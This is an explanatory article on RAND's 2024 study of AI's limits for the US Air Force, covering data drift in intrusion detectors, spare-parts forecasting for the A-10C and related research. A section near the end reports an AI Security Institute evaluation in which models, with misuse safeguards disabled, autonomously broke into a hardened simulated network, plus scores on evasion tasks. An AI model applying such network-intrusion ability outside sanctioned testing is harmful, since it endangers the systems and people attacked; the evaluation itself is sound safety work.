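# RAND's 2024 study "Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters"

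## What the Air Force asked and what kind of answer RAND gave

*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* is a five-volume study published in 2024 by the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research institution. The US Department of the Air Force (DAF), which includes the Air Force and the Space Force, sponsored the study. Project AIR FORCE, the part of RAND that does research for the department, carried it out. The Air Force wanted to know, in broad terms, what artificial intelligence (AI) cannot do in war. RAND answered with four cases: defending computer networks, predicting aircraft part failures, wargaming, and planning air missions.

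In an earlier study for the Air Force, RAND considered whether and how the service could use the kind of AI that had reached superhuman skill at increasingly complex games. The study looked at military planning and at command and control, which is how commanders direct their forces. The potential benefits included faster decisions and a greater capacity to handle large amounts of varied data.

### The five volumes

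Twelve people wrote the study, in overlapping teams. Volume 1 (Menthe, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a 34-page summary whose print edition is dated 29 March 2024. RAND published volumes 2 and 3 on 3 January 2024. Volume 2, *Distributional Shift in Cybersecurity Datasets* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), covers the detection of network intrusions and malware (hostile software), and the loss of accuracy when new data no longer resemble the old. Volume 3, *Predictive Maintenance* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024), covers the kits of spare parts that flying units take on deployment, and whether AI could better predict which parts will fail.

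Geist, Frank and Menthe (2024) wrote Volume 4, *Wargames*. A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and learn from the results. In Volume 5, *Mission Planning*, which followed on 23 January, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) examined how planners assign aircraft and other assets to targets and route them there, with a test on flights into defended airspace.

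RAND says it chose these four areas because they reflect the wide variety of possible uses and bring out different kinds of limits. Because RAND chose them for variety rather than as a representative sample, they can show that a particular obstacle exists and how it works, but they cannot be used to estimate the share of military tasks that AI cannot do.

### The systems that RAND tested

Most of the study concerns machine learning, in which a programmer supplies examples, called training data, instead of writing the rules. The programmer also supplies a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, which a training algorithm changes step by step to reduce a cost function. The cost function measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. To build an intrusion detector, for instance, engineers might collect records of network traffic, label each as an attack or as normal,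 train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. The test score is a good guide to later performance only if later traffic resembles the test records. If an event appears once or never in the training data, the model has very little from which to estimate how often the event will occur.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after them, so it does not need a stock of correct answers. Over many trials, the training algorithm makes the actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. For an aircraft route, a designer might give points for reaching the target and deduct them for time spent within range of enemy radar. This formula, called the reward function, has to include everything the commander cares about. Scholl and colleagues warned that people unfamiliar with mission planning may not recognise undesirable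 behaviour, and so cannot write a suitable reward function. RL thus reduces the need for historical records, but its results depend on the simulator and on whoever sets the reward.

RAND's experiments used narrow models, each built for one task, such as sorting network traffic or predicting part failures. None was a general language-model agent, a system built on a model trained on very large amounts of text that can do many kinds of task and use other software to do them. The use of narrow models was consistent with other RAND advice at the time. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) suggested that the Department of Defense consider narrow AI for smaller problems before pursuing broad AI for complex ones. They thought this might carry less risk and help train broader systems later. Anthony Jacques and Gary Briggs co-wrote that report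 and also worked on the study of limits.

### Four kinds of evidence

The four cases rest on quite different evidence, and a planner can rely on each for different things.

For cybersecurity, Steier and colleagues worked with datasets and recommended that an organisation divide its data into segments to estimate how quickly the data lose their value for training. This test takes little effort to repeat and measures the decay directly instead of assuming it, but it only measures past decay. An opponent who deliberately changes methods may make a detector obsolete much faster than the measured rate, and a rate found on one dataset may not hold on another network.

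In the maintenance volume, Zhang and colleagues ran several machine-learning models on historical data for the A-10C, a ground-attack aircraft, and compared them with the software the Air Force already used. One of their research questions, reprinted in Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024), was how well the existing method performs against the historical record. This is a strong design for choosing between two methods because the true outcome is known and both are tested on the same data. However, the test covers only one type of aircraft, and RAND expected that any extension would have to proceed part by part and platform by platform. RAND was also unsure whether spares kits developed from peacetime data would be adequate in wartime, which a better score on peacetime records does not show.

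Scholl and colleagues compared an AI planner with an optimisation method in a simulation, using RAND's in-house modelling software. The task was to get a group of aircraft through enemy airspace. In a simulator, researchers can vary the threats at will and repeat a flight as often as they like, which no air force can do with real aircraft and missiles. But the simulated world is simpler than the real one, and Scholl and colleagues gave that relative simplicity as one reason mission planning had attracted interest in reinforcement learning. The test can show how the two methods compare under the simulator's rules, but how either would perform against real air defences depends on how closely those rules match them.

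The wargames volume is an assessment. Geist and colleagues classified wargames by purpose and by the tasks involved in running them, then judged where AI would be technically feasible and worth its cost. An assessment can cover activities for which no dataset or simulator exists, and it can help an official decide where to spend money first. However, it doesn't produce an error rate, and its judgements of feasibility and cost become outdated as AI improves, probably faster than the other three kinds of evidence.

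### Conditional limits

RAND's findings are better read as conditional limits, which are claims that AI cannot do something while a stated condition holds. They give no date for when the condition will end, and this evidence could not show that AI will never do something or will not do it before a certain year. Fully stated, a conditional limit includes the condition, a kind of system, a task, and a standard that the system fails to reach.

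It helps to spell out the condition, kind of system, task and standard in a claim about AI's limits, because changing any one of them changes the claim. In volume 3, for example, Zhang and colleagues advised the Air Force to use AI to predict failures, but not for the larger problem of deciding which parts to send from which depot to which base. The task here is distributing spares, and the system is a learning algorithm that needs a lot of data. The condition is that splitting the failure records among many depots and bases leaves too few in each group. The standard is low, since it only requires the algorithms to learn something useful, and RAND argued that they could not.

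The conditions fall into three groups. The first concerns data, which may be too old or too scarce. Steier and colleagues observed that when only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which limits performance. Zhang and colleagues faced a different shortage, since there were almost no wartime records.

How well AI performs also depends on the structure of the problem. In RAND's comparison, AI typically did worse than operations research (OR), a family of mathematical methods that find the best solution to a precisely stated problem. Scholl and colleagues did not find this surprising. If an OR method has found the true optimum of a fixed problem, a learning system can at best equal it, however much training it gets. The comparison changes when the situation shifts during the mission, because the OR solution was computed for the original problem.

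The remaining conditions concern the Air Force's own tools. Analysts had to extract historical data from its maintenance systems by hand, through scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and then clean it. In mission planning, developers must connect a simulator to an AI framework that is often written in another programming language. These obstacles have little to do with AI itself, and an organisation can remove them with money and engineering time. Scholl and colleagues described the simulator connection as a one-time investment for each simulation environment.

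A single case can fall under more than one heading. Predictive maintenance, for example, is limited by both scarce wartime data and awkward databases, and a new database would not make the data less scarce.

RAND's wording supports reading these limits as conditional. Scholl and colleagues began their advice on the best use of RL in mission planning with "For now" and told the DAF to keep monitoring the field for advances it could adopt, which would be pointless if the limits were permanent. Zhang and colleagues wrote that "current AI capabilities" are data hungry and better suited to narrow problems. Their most absolute claim, that "AI cannot alleviate the scarcity of wartime data", is also conditional, because a long war would produce the missing records. They added that regular retraining could keep the models adaptable in wartime.

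In RAND's summaries, volumes 2, 3 and 5 give no year or probability for any capability. They do mention other periods of time. Steier and colleagues, for example, proposed estimating a cybersecurity system's shelf life, meaning the time before its operators must retrain it completely. Such an estimate applies to one trained model and doesn't predict when AI in general will overcome the problem. So nobody can score the study as they would score a forecaster who gave an event a 30 per cent chance of happening by 2026.

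### How to test such a claim later

A conditional limit is still open to test, provided that one looks at the condition before looking at the result.

Where the condition persists, systems of the same kind should still fall short. If one succeeds without any change in the data, the problem or the tools, RAND was wrong. Some evidence suggests that the institutional conditions have lasted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that in September 2025, senior officers and industry experts at a conference were still struggling with the extensive data and the technical and human infrastructure that AI needs. This evidence concerns the Air Force in general and doesn't show what has happened to any particular database.

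Once somebody removes the condition a claim depends on, the claim no longer applies, but it has been neither confirmed nor refuted. If the Air Force built an automatic connection to its maintenance records, the sentence about drop-down lists would be out of date, and researchers could then find out whether the awkward access had been the real obstacle or had hidden another one.

The condition may also remain while another kind of system avoids it. A general language model does not need a separate training set for every office task, and such models are already in military use. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, the US headquarters for operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a software platform. Richards and Arrington (2026) report in *The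 Machine Staff* that an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 was assigned to build courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. This task is much broader than finding a route through air defences.

A bypass of this kind would not invalidate RAND's finding about narrow models, but it would make the finding far less important to a planner. A headquarters' reliance on a system does not establish a bypass, because reliance does not measure how good the plans were. General ability also does not supply facts that nobody has recorded. A language model has no more wartime failure records for the A-10C than the Air Force does.

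### RAND's report of January 2026

In 2026 RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, including Edward Geist, who co-wrote volumes 1 and 4 of the 2024 study. The 2024 volumes look for the point at which existing systems fail. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the 2026 report instead assumes that AI has removed human brainpower as a bottleneck, and works out what would then happen to war. It examines four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

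The argument about quantity uses the Lanchester square law, a First World War-era model of attrition. It defines a force's fighting strength as the lethality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog gives the example of 300 excellent aircraft, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, against 950 cheap drones. The aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. The break-even point is 900 drones, because a ninefold advantage in lethality offsets only a threefold disadvantage in numbers. Nine is roughly the advantage that Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51D in 1945, and RAND's analysts treat it as about the most one side could hope for against a sophisticated enemy.

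AI matters here because it could make fighters cheaper. A robotic fighter needs no pilot, life support or training flights, and RAND estimates that one resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20, so three would cost less than one J-20. The law is a strong simplification because it assumes that every aircraft can engage every other and that lethality stays constant throughout the battle.

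The report's general advice, as Burdette presents it, is that the US military should look for ways to use AI that draw on mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Under mission command, senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them. RAND's analysts think this practice would last even if headquarters had a highly intelligent AI, because headquarters and forward units each know things the other does not, and more intelligence at either level would not supply the missing information.

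The study makes a similar argument about finding a hidden enemy. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows, and an enemy can make the cases harder with cheap decoys. But NP-hardness concerns worst cases, and approximate answers are often good enough in practice. The study's other point, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have, is more robust. The scarcity of wartime data described in volume 3 is a limit of this type, and it would remain under the assumption of 2026. The 2024 algorithms' need for large training sets might not, since it belongs to a particular kind of system.

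## Data that go out of date: detecting intrusions and malware

Steier and colleagues wrote the cybersecurity volume mainly for large organisations, such as headquarters, that have the computing power to run AI defences and update them regularly. They examine distributional shift, which occurs when the data a system processes in use differ appreciably from the data its makers used to train and test it.

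### A change in the inputs or in their meaning

A detector takes a set of measurements, x, such as the size and timing of a connection, and assigns a label, y, either "attack" or "harmless". The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of measurements and label. Distributional shift means that p(x, y) has changed since training. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), the change can be in how often each kind of input occurs, p(x), or in how likely a given input is to be an attack, p(y | x).

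Statisticians call a change in p(x) alone a covariate shift. Suppose an air base moves its files to a cloud service, and its computers start sending large encrypted uploads all day. The uploads are harmless, but the detector has little basis for judging them because its training data contain hardly any like them. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes shifts in harmless traffic as a common form of drift in intrusion detection that often causes a sharp rise in false alarms.

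*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines a concept shift as a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays the same. For example, only IT staff might have used a remote-administration tool when engineers collected the training data. If intruders later steal the staff's passwords and imitate their sessions closely enough, the traffic looks the same as before, but such a session is now more likely to be an attack.

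Old examples are still correctly labeled after a covariate shift, but they cover too little of the new traffic. After a concept shift, some of the labels are wrong, and training on them makes the detector worse. Security researchers often use "concept drift" for both kinds of shift. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) defines it narrowly as a change in the relation between inputs and target, whereas *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to gradual changes in the inputs.

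### RAND's argument

Steier and colleagues argue that old records lose value for training because attacks and networks change. Where only recent records help, an organisation cannot use most of what it has collected, so the detector learns from a smaller set, which limits its performance. This limit applies only to a detector that has to learn from recent labelled examples.

There is strong evidence that old records lose value. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, affecting both the attacks and the normal traffic around them. Attackers can also check their work in advance, and according to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools.

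Haque and colleagues measured the loss on just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained several standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing, and then tested them on later apps. These are the results for LightGBM, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

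| Date of the test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 (held-back months) | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

False alarms became rarer as the classifier aged, so an operator who judged it by user complaints would have thought it was improving. The share of malware missed is the most reliable measure here, because F1 also depends on the proportion of malware in the test set, and the researchers found few malicious apps for some later years. The results also varied widely; in 2016–17 the standard deviation of F1 across years and repeated runs was 28 points.

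The same type of classifier declined less on an older dataset called API Graph, where its F1 fell from 86.0 on apps from 2013 to 68.2 on apps from 2015–18. The probability that it would rate a random malicious app as more suspicious than a random harmless one fell only from 98.9 to 95.7 per cent, so much of the loss in F1 may have come from an alarm threshold that no longer suited the data. Resetting a threshold is much easier than retraining a classifier. On LAMDA the same probability fell from 99.6 to 78.0 per cent, which a new threshold cannot fix.

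The claim that only recent data help is harder to test, because a fresh training set usually differs from an old one in size as well as age. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) kept the size constant at 60 training examples per model. They sorted 23,190 Android malware samples by date, divided them into batches of 50, and trained classifiers to tell one malware family from another. Some classifiers learned only from the oldest batch, and others were retrained on every new batch. The retrained models were much more accurate. The design probably exaggerates the gain, because the researchers tuned each new model on the same samples they used to score it. The old models had that advantage only on the oldest batch.

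Old records still have some use. Haque and colleagues cite earlier work in which malware detectors that kept learning from new data forgot what they had learned before, and replaying old samples during training helped. This is consistent with the wording of Steier and colleagues, who call recency significant alongside data quality and apply the limit to "cases in which data must be recent to be useful".

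In those cases the size of the training set depends on how fast labelled examples arrive and how long they stay useful. If, for illustration, analysts label 1,000 attacks a month and each record stays useful for six months, the detector never has more than 6,000 useful records to learn from, even after ten years. It has at most six records of an attack type that appears once a month. The organisation can enlarge the set by labelling faster, and *Trident* describes regular retraining on newly labelled samples as effective. But experts have to do the labelling, which is slow and costly.

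The argument is weakest on how much a smaller training set matters. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) retrained intrusion detectors with either 512 or 2,000 examples of each class. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's success rates on attacks and on harmless traffic. The larger sets raised it by 0.5, 1.7 and 0.4 points on three standard datasets. A smaller set therefore does limit performance, but the effect is small next to the tens of points that the LAMDA classifiers lost as their training data aged. The comparison is rough, since the datasets and tasks differ. The experiment also didn't test detectors with only a handful of examples of a new attack, where size probably matters most.

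### Segmentation, decay rate and shelf life

Steier and colleagues recommended a segmentation test, in which an analyst divides the data by date, trains a model on one period and tests it on each later period. The decay rate is how much the model's score falls per month. To estimate the shelf life, the analyst divides the largest fall the operator can tolerate by the decay rate.

*AsmRAG* (2026) tested EMBER, a standard classifier for Windows malware, on files from four successive periods between June 2023 and December 2024. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.948 to 0.936, 0.922 and then 0.905. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 13.5 months apart, so the decay rate was 0.043 / 13.5, or about 0.003 a month. If an operator required an F1 of at least 0.90 (an illustrative minimum), the classifier would, at that rate, reach the limit about 15 months after the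 midpoint of the first period.

The estimate is only as good as the split. *DRMD* (2025) lists three conditions for a valid test:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- All the test samples must come from the same period, since otherwise a model could score well by telling old files from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test set must match the share in real use.

A random split breaks the rule about age because the model trains on samples from the test period, which makes its score too high. Many datasets also cover too short a time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift however an analyst splits it, and that most security benchmarks have no usable time axis.

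Testing from only one starting date can also mislead, if the following month was unusual. Elastic, a software company, dealt with this problem in an early test described in *Beware Steep Decline*. It trained nine versions of a malware classifier, each on the files seen up to the end of a different month from March to November 2017, and scored each on the months that followed.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

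As an additional check, Steier and colleagues recommended well-known statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It needs no labels. The analyst takes one measurement, such as the duration of a connection, from an old sample and a new one. For every value x, the cumulative distribution F(x) gives the share of the sample at or below x. The test statistic, as DataEval's *Distribution Shift* defines it, is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

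D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

Suppose that 62 per cent of 1,000 connections from last year lasted five seconds or less, against 52 per cent of 1,000 connections from this week. If the gap is no larger at any other duration, then D, the largest gap, is 0.10. For samples of size n and m, the 5 per cent threshold is about 1.36 × √((n + m) / nm), or 1.36 × √(2,000 / 1,000,000) = 0.061 in this case. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap larger than 0.061 in about one comparison in 20, and a gap of at least 0.10 in about one in 11,000, so the analyst can conclude that the durations have shifted.

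This doesn't show that the detector has become worse. The test compares only values of x, not y, so it cannot reveal a pure concept shift. In the example of the stolen passwords, the two curves would coincide while the detector missed every intrusion. The test also covers one measurement at a time, so it can miss a change in how two measurements are related.

The test can also raise an alarm when nothing that matters to the detector has changed. New backup software, for example, may change the duration of connections without affecting the features the detector uses. Large samples make such alarms more likely, because with a million connections in each sample the threshold falls to about 0.002, and almost any two weeks of real traffic will differ by that much. An analyst who tests 40 unchanged measurements at the 5 per cent level should also expect about two false alarms. DataEval describes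 corrections for this, including the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. They tried several tests of this kind, including Kolmogorov-Smirnov, and concluded that such monitors are "blind to model degradation". A more sensitive monitor didn't lead to better decisions about replacing a detector. Tracking the detector's errors would be more direct, but it requires true labels, which usually arrive late in malware detection, according to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026).

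Label-free alarms can still save work. Berruz Chungata and colleagues trained far fewer models by retraining only after such an alarm, and their classifiers were almost as accurate as those retrained on every batch. A false alarm may also do little harm beyond causing an unnecessary retraining. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that always installing the retrained detector did at least as well as never updating it in all 13 replays of real traffic in its original order.

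### Language models as detectors

Detectors built on large language models do not depend on recent labelled samples in the same way. In *Moirae* (2026), several language-model agents examine an Android app's behaviour as it runs, without any training on labelled malware. Their accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent on apps from 2017 to 2021, while that of a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5 to 61.5 per cent. *MARD* (2026), which also uses several agents, reports an F1 score above 84 per cent throughout a five-year test.

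These results are encouraging, but they don't quite test detection of future malware. A language model in use in 2026 has probably been trained on text written after 2021, including published analyses of the malware in the test, an advantage the conventional detectors didn't have. Moirae also caught only about 77 per cent of the malware from 2021, partly because some malicious apps did nothing suspicious while the system was monitoring them.

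*AsmRAG* used more recent files. Its system compares the code of a new file with known samples and uses a language model to judge the similarity. The system lost 1.7 points of F1 over the period in which EMBER lost 4.3, so drift was a smaller problem by this measure but did not disappear. According to the paper, the decline was slower because new variants often keep the malicious logic of older ones while their surface features change. All three systems examine files, so their results provide little evidence about network traffic, where a detector must judge far more items in far less time.

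### AI as the attacker

The most striking recent results in AI and cybersecurity are about attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Only that April, AISI had reported that a model had completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

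The models had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator account in the company's research division, starting on a machine with network access but no login details. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, they formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

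Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. Each computer ran automatic protection software, but no human or AI was there to respond to alarms. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

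Zero Energy measured the ability to attack a network, while RAND's claim is about detecting intrusions. An attacker needs only one route and can keep looking for hours if nobody responds. A detector has to judge every connection, and its value depends on how many attacks it misses and how many false alarms it raises. AISI's result therefore doesn't contradict RAND's finding about classifiers, but it does show that a new kind of system can work out how to attack an unfamiliar network without training on that network's past traffic.

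The result may even strengthen the premise that attacks change. If a model can devise new techniques for a few hundred dollars, attackers can vary their methods more often, and detectors will go out of date sooner. But a model that gets better at breaking in does not necessarily get better at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model averaged 100 per cent on individual tasks in simulated network attack, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks the two models were nearly equal, at 52 and 51 per cent.

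Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks. A repair works against any attack that depends on the weakness, including attacks that appear in no training set, so this approach avoids the problem of ageing data. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may fundamentally strengthen defence over the longer term if investment and coordination continue.

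## Data that are scarce: predicting which aircraft parts will fail

Records of aircraft failures build up slowly, unlike network security records, which arrive every second but go out of date. Many parts fail so rarely that years of maintenance produce only a handful of examples, almost none of them from a war. Zhang and colleagues studied how this shortage affects the choice of parts for a deployed unit's spares kit.

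### The readiness spares package

A readiness spares package (RSP) is a kit of spare parts meant to keep a deployed unit self-sufficient for 30 days. The Air Force has to fill the kit in advance, so if the forecast is wrong, the unit has to manage with the parts it has until new supplies arrive.

Stocking too many parts is expensive. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, cites a 1999 report that the US Department of Defense had a 60 per cent excess of spare parts. There was no demand for 18 per cent of the parts, which were worth $1.5 billion. Stocking too few grounds aircraft, since one missing part can keep a jet from flying even if the rest of the kit is full. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Meink Orders Shift of Maintenance Effort to High-Priority Fleets amid Parts Shortages*, the average readiness rate across the Air Force's fleets was 67.15 per cent in fiscal 2024,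 the lowest in at least a decade. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Challenges to Aircraft Readiness*, the head of Air Combat Command says he would spend his first extra dollar on spares, including deployed kits, though he doesn't expect money to fix the problem quickly.

The 30-day period comes from an expectation that no supplies would reach a unit in that time, according to Beckley's (2007) Air Force thesis, *Sizing Mobility Readiness Spares Packages for Today's Warfighting Units*. Studies of combat in the preceding decade suggested that this expectation was outdated, and Beckley looked for a kit that would last at least until day 20. An enemy able to attack supply routes could make a 30-day kit necessary again.

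### How the Air Force fills the kit

The Air Force uses the aircraft sustainability model (ASM) to choose the parts. According to Aerospace & Defense Technology, the Logistics Management Institute (LMI) created this software in the 1970s to fill an earlier type of war reserve kit.

ASM starts by predicting how many times each part will fail at a base within 30 days. It uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k failures when the average number is λ:

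P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

The Poisson distribution suits failures that occur independently and at a constant average rate. It needs only one number for each part, the mean, which is convenient when records are few. But that number also determines how much the count varies from month to month, because the distribution's variance equals its mean.

ASM then compares the predicted failures with the stock on the shelf to calculate expected backorders, the average number of requests that the stock cannot meet. For a kit with s spares, the formula is:

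expected backorders = Σ (k − s) · P(k), summed over every k greater than s

In an illustrative case, a part fails twice on average in 30 days and the kit holds three spares. The kit runs short only if the part fails four or more times. The probability of that is about 14 per cent, and expected backorders are 0.22. If war doubles the average to four failures, expected backorders rise about sixfold, to 1.35, because the three spares cover most of the peacetime failures and leave few for the additional ones.

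| Spares in the kit | Expected backorders, average of 2 failures | Expected backorders, average of 4 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The next step is to convert backorders into aircraft availability, the share of aircraft that are not waiting for a part. Suppose the unit has 12 aircraft, each carrying one of the part. Expected backorders of 0.22 mean that about 1.8 per cent of the aircraft lack it. If each aircraft has 20 such parts and they fail at random, availability is about 0.982 to the power of 20, or 69 per cent. With wartime backorders of 1.35 for every part, availability falls to 9 per cent. The real drop would be smaller, because mechanics can take working parts from one grounded aircraft to repair another.

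Finally, ASM ranks possible purchases by the availability they add divided by their cost, according to LMI's *Aircraft Sustainability Model (ASM®) Sparing Model*. A fourth spare for the part above would prevent 0.14 backorders in peacetime. If it costs $10,000, it is a better purchase than the first spare of a $50,000 part that fails 0.5 times on average, which would prevent 0.39 backorders, or only 0.08 per $10,000. LMI says this approach typically saves 20 to 30 per cent compared with methods that consider each item separately. It also says the ranking guarantees the best availability for the money, but this is true only if the failure forecasts are right. In the example of the doubled failure rate, ASM would still show 69 per cent availability until somebody changed λ.

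### The A-10C test

Zhang and colleagues compared ASM's forecasts with the A-10C's historical record and found them poor for many parts. Their AI model predicted failures better, which made it much more cost-effective. They also found that updating the existing approach with data brought it "quite close" to the AI model. RAND's summary does not quantify these gains.

This last finding matters most for judging what AI contributed. If the Air Force can get an improvement by putting better data into its old method, that improvement comes from the data. Machine learning accounts only for the remaining difference between the updated method and the AI model, which RAND found to be small.

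An example shows how new data alone could do so much. Defense-Aerospace reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink complained of a part that is supposed to last 400 hours but lasts 100. If a unit flies 800 hours in 30 days, a planner who trusts the 400-hour figure will expect two failures, but the true average is eight. With three spares, expected backorders are about 5.0, not the 0.22 the planner would calculate. Correcting λ removes this error without any AI.

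A learning model can still help where demand doesn't follow a Poisson distribution. If a part fails four times in every second month and never in the months between, the average is two failures a month, but a stock of three spares leaves an average of 0.5 backorders a month, more than twice the Poisson estimate. *Dedicated maintenance and repair shop control for spare parts networks* (2023) cites tests in which demand for spare parts often fitted a Poisson process poorly. The Poisson formula isn't always much worse, though. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) compared nine methods on retail data, and the Poisson forecast had the lowest cost under one of four sets of cost assumptions and came within 4 per cent of the best under the others. Although the data cover shop goods rather than aircraft parts, the result supports RAND's advice to introduce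 AI case by case.

The Air Force could therefore get much of the benefit by updating the failure rates in software it already owns. This would be a mistake only if AI does far better on a few parts despite the similar overall results, since a few parts can ground a fleet.

### Failures too rare to learn from

Zhang and colleagues say that one of AI's main limitations for this task is that it cannot estimate truly rare events. A standard research dataset from Britain's Royal Air Force, also used in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, covers 5,000 spare parts for 84 months each. If a part is needed once in ten years on average, the chance that those seven years of records contain no request for it is about 50 per cent. An algorithm that learned only from such an empty record could not distinguish the part from one that never fails.

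Even a model with the correct failure rate may make useless predictions. For a part that fails this rarely, "no failures next month" is right more than 99 per cent of the time, so a model scored on accuracy will always predict zero failures.

RAND's first remedy is to change the cost function so that predicting too few failures costs more than predicting too many. If a missing part costs nine times as much as an unused one, the best forecast is the lowest number that failures will exceed no more than 10 per cent of the time. If failures follow a Poisson distribution with an average of two, this raises the forecast from two to four. For the part that fails once in ten years, the best forecast is still zero, and it rises to one only when a shortage costs about 120 times as much as a surplus. At that ratio, a planner with 1,000 such parts would buy 1,000 spares and use about eight in a month.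 Changing the cost function lets the Air Force decide how many extra spares to buy, but it doesn't help predict which parts will fail. RAND also suggests relying on the Poisson distribution for these parts where it predicts too many failures.

Survival analysis makes better use of the few records there are by estimating how long a part lasts instead of counting failures per month. If three of 100 pumps have failed and the other 97 are still running after 500 hours, the analysis can use data from all 100, because each working pump is known to last more than 500 hours. It can also show that old pumps fail more often than new ones, which a single average rate would not. But it cannot estimate the effect of something no pump in the records has been exposed to, such as shrapnel.

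### A war that nobody has recorded

More years of peacetime flying would supply more examples of rare failures, but not of wartime ones. War may bring more flying, rougher handling and battle damage, which would shift the distribution of the data. Planners can predict some of this shift. For example, if they expect a unit to double its flying hours, they can double λ for parts that wear out in flight. RAND therefore wrote that the Air Force would need additional assumptions and policy decisions to make up for the missing data.

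Some wartime records exist, but they are scarce. Smith (2004), in *The Operational Impact of Mobility Readiness Spares Package Configuration*, examined the spare-parts kits in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US-led war in Iraq that began in 2003. Such records are a doubtful guide to a war against an enemy with modern air defences.

RAND proposed regular retraining during wartime, which can improve later supplies but not the kit of parts that has to last the first 30 days, because a unit packs that kit before the first wartime failure. Regular updating is also not an advantage unique to AI, since an analyst can update a Poisson rate just as often.

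Early wartime data will also be hard to interpret. If one unit expects two failures of a part and has four, chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in seven. If ten units together expect 20 and have 40, chance alone would produce at least that many less than one time in 10,000. The Air Force will learn fastest if it quickly combines the records of all its units, which depends on its databases.

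### Records that analysts extract by hand

RAND's analysts took their data from LIMS-EV, an Air Force logistics system, and doubted that repeating the manual work for many aircraft types was realistic. According to Aerospace & Defense Technology, the databases work well for their original purposes but were not designed for studying past failures or training AI. Zhang and colleagues therefore put a data pipeline, which would move data automatically from the databases to the models, ahead of all their other recommendations. Until the Air Force had one, they considered AI practical only as a proof of concept.

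Updating ASM, the cheaper alternative, faces the same obstacle because it also requires the failure records. The pipeline is therefore worth building even if the Air Force never adopts machine learning for its kits.

### Why RAND kept AI out of distribution

RAND left the distribution of parts to ASM because splitting the failures by depot and base would leave too few for each combination. If a part failed 60 times in a year across three depots and ten bases, each of the 30 combinations would have two failures on average. The typical relative error of a rate estimated from a Poisson count is about one divided by the square root of the count, so it would rise from 13 per cent for all 60 failures to 71 per cent for two.

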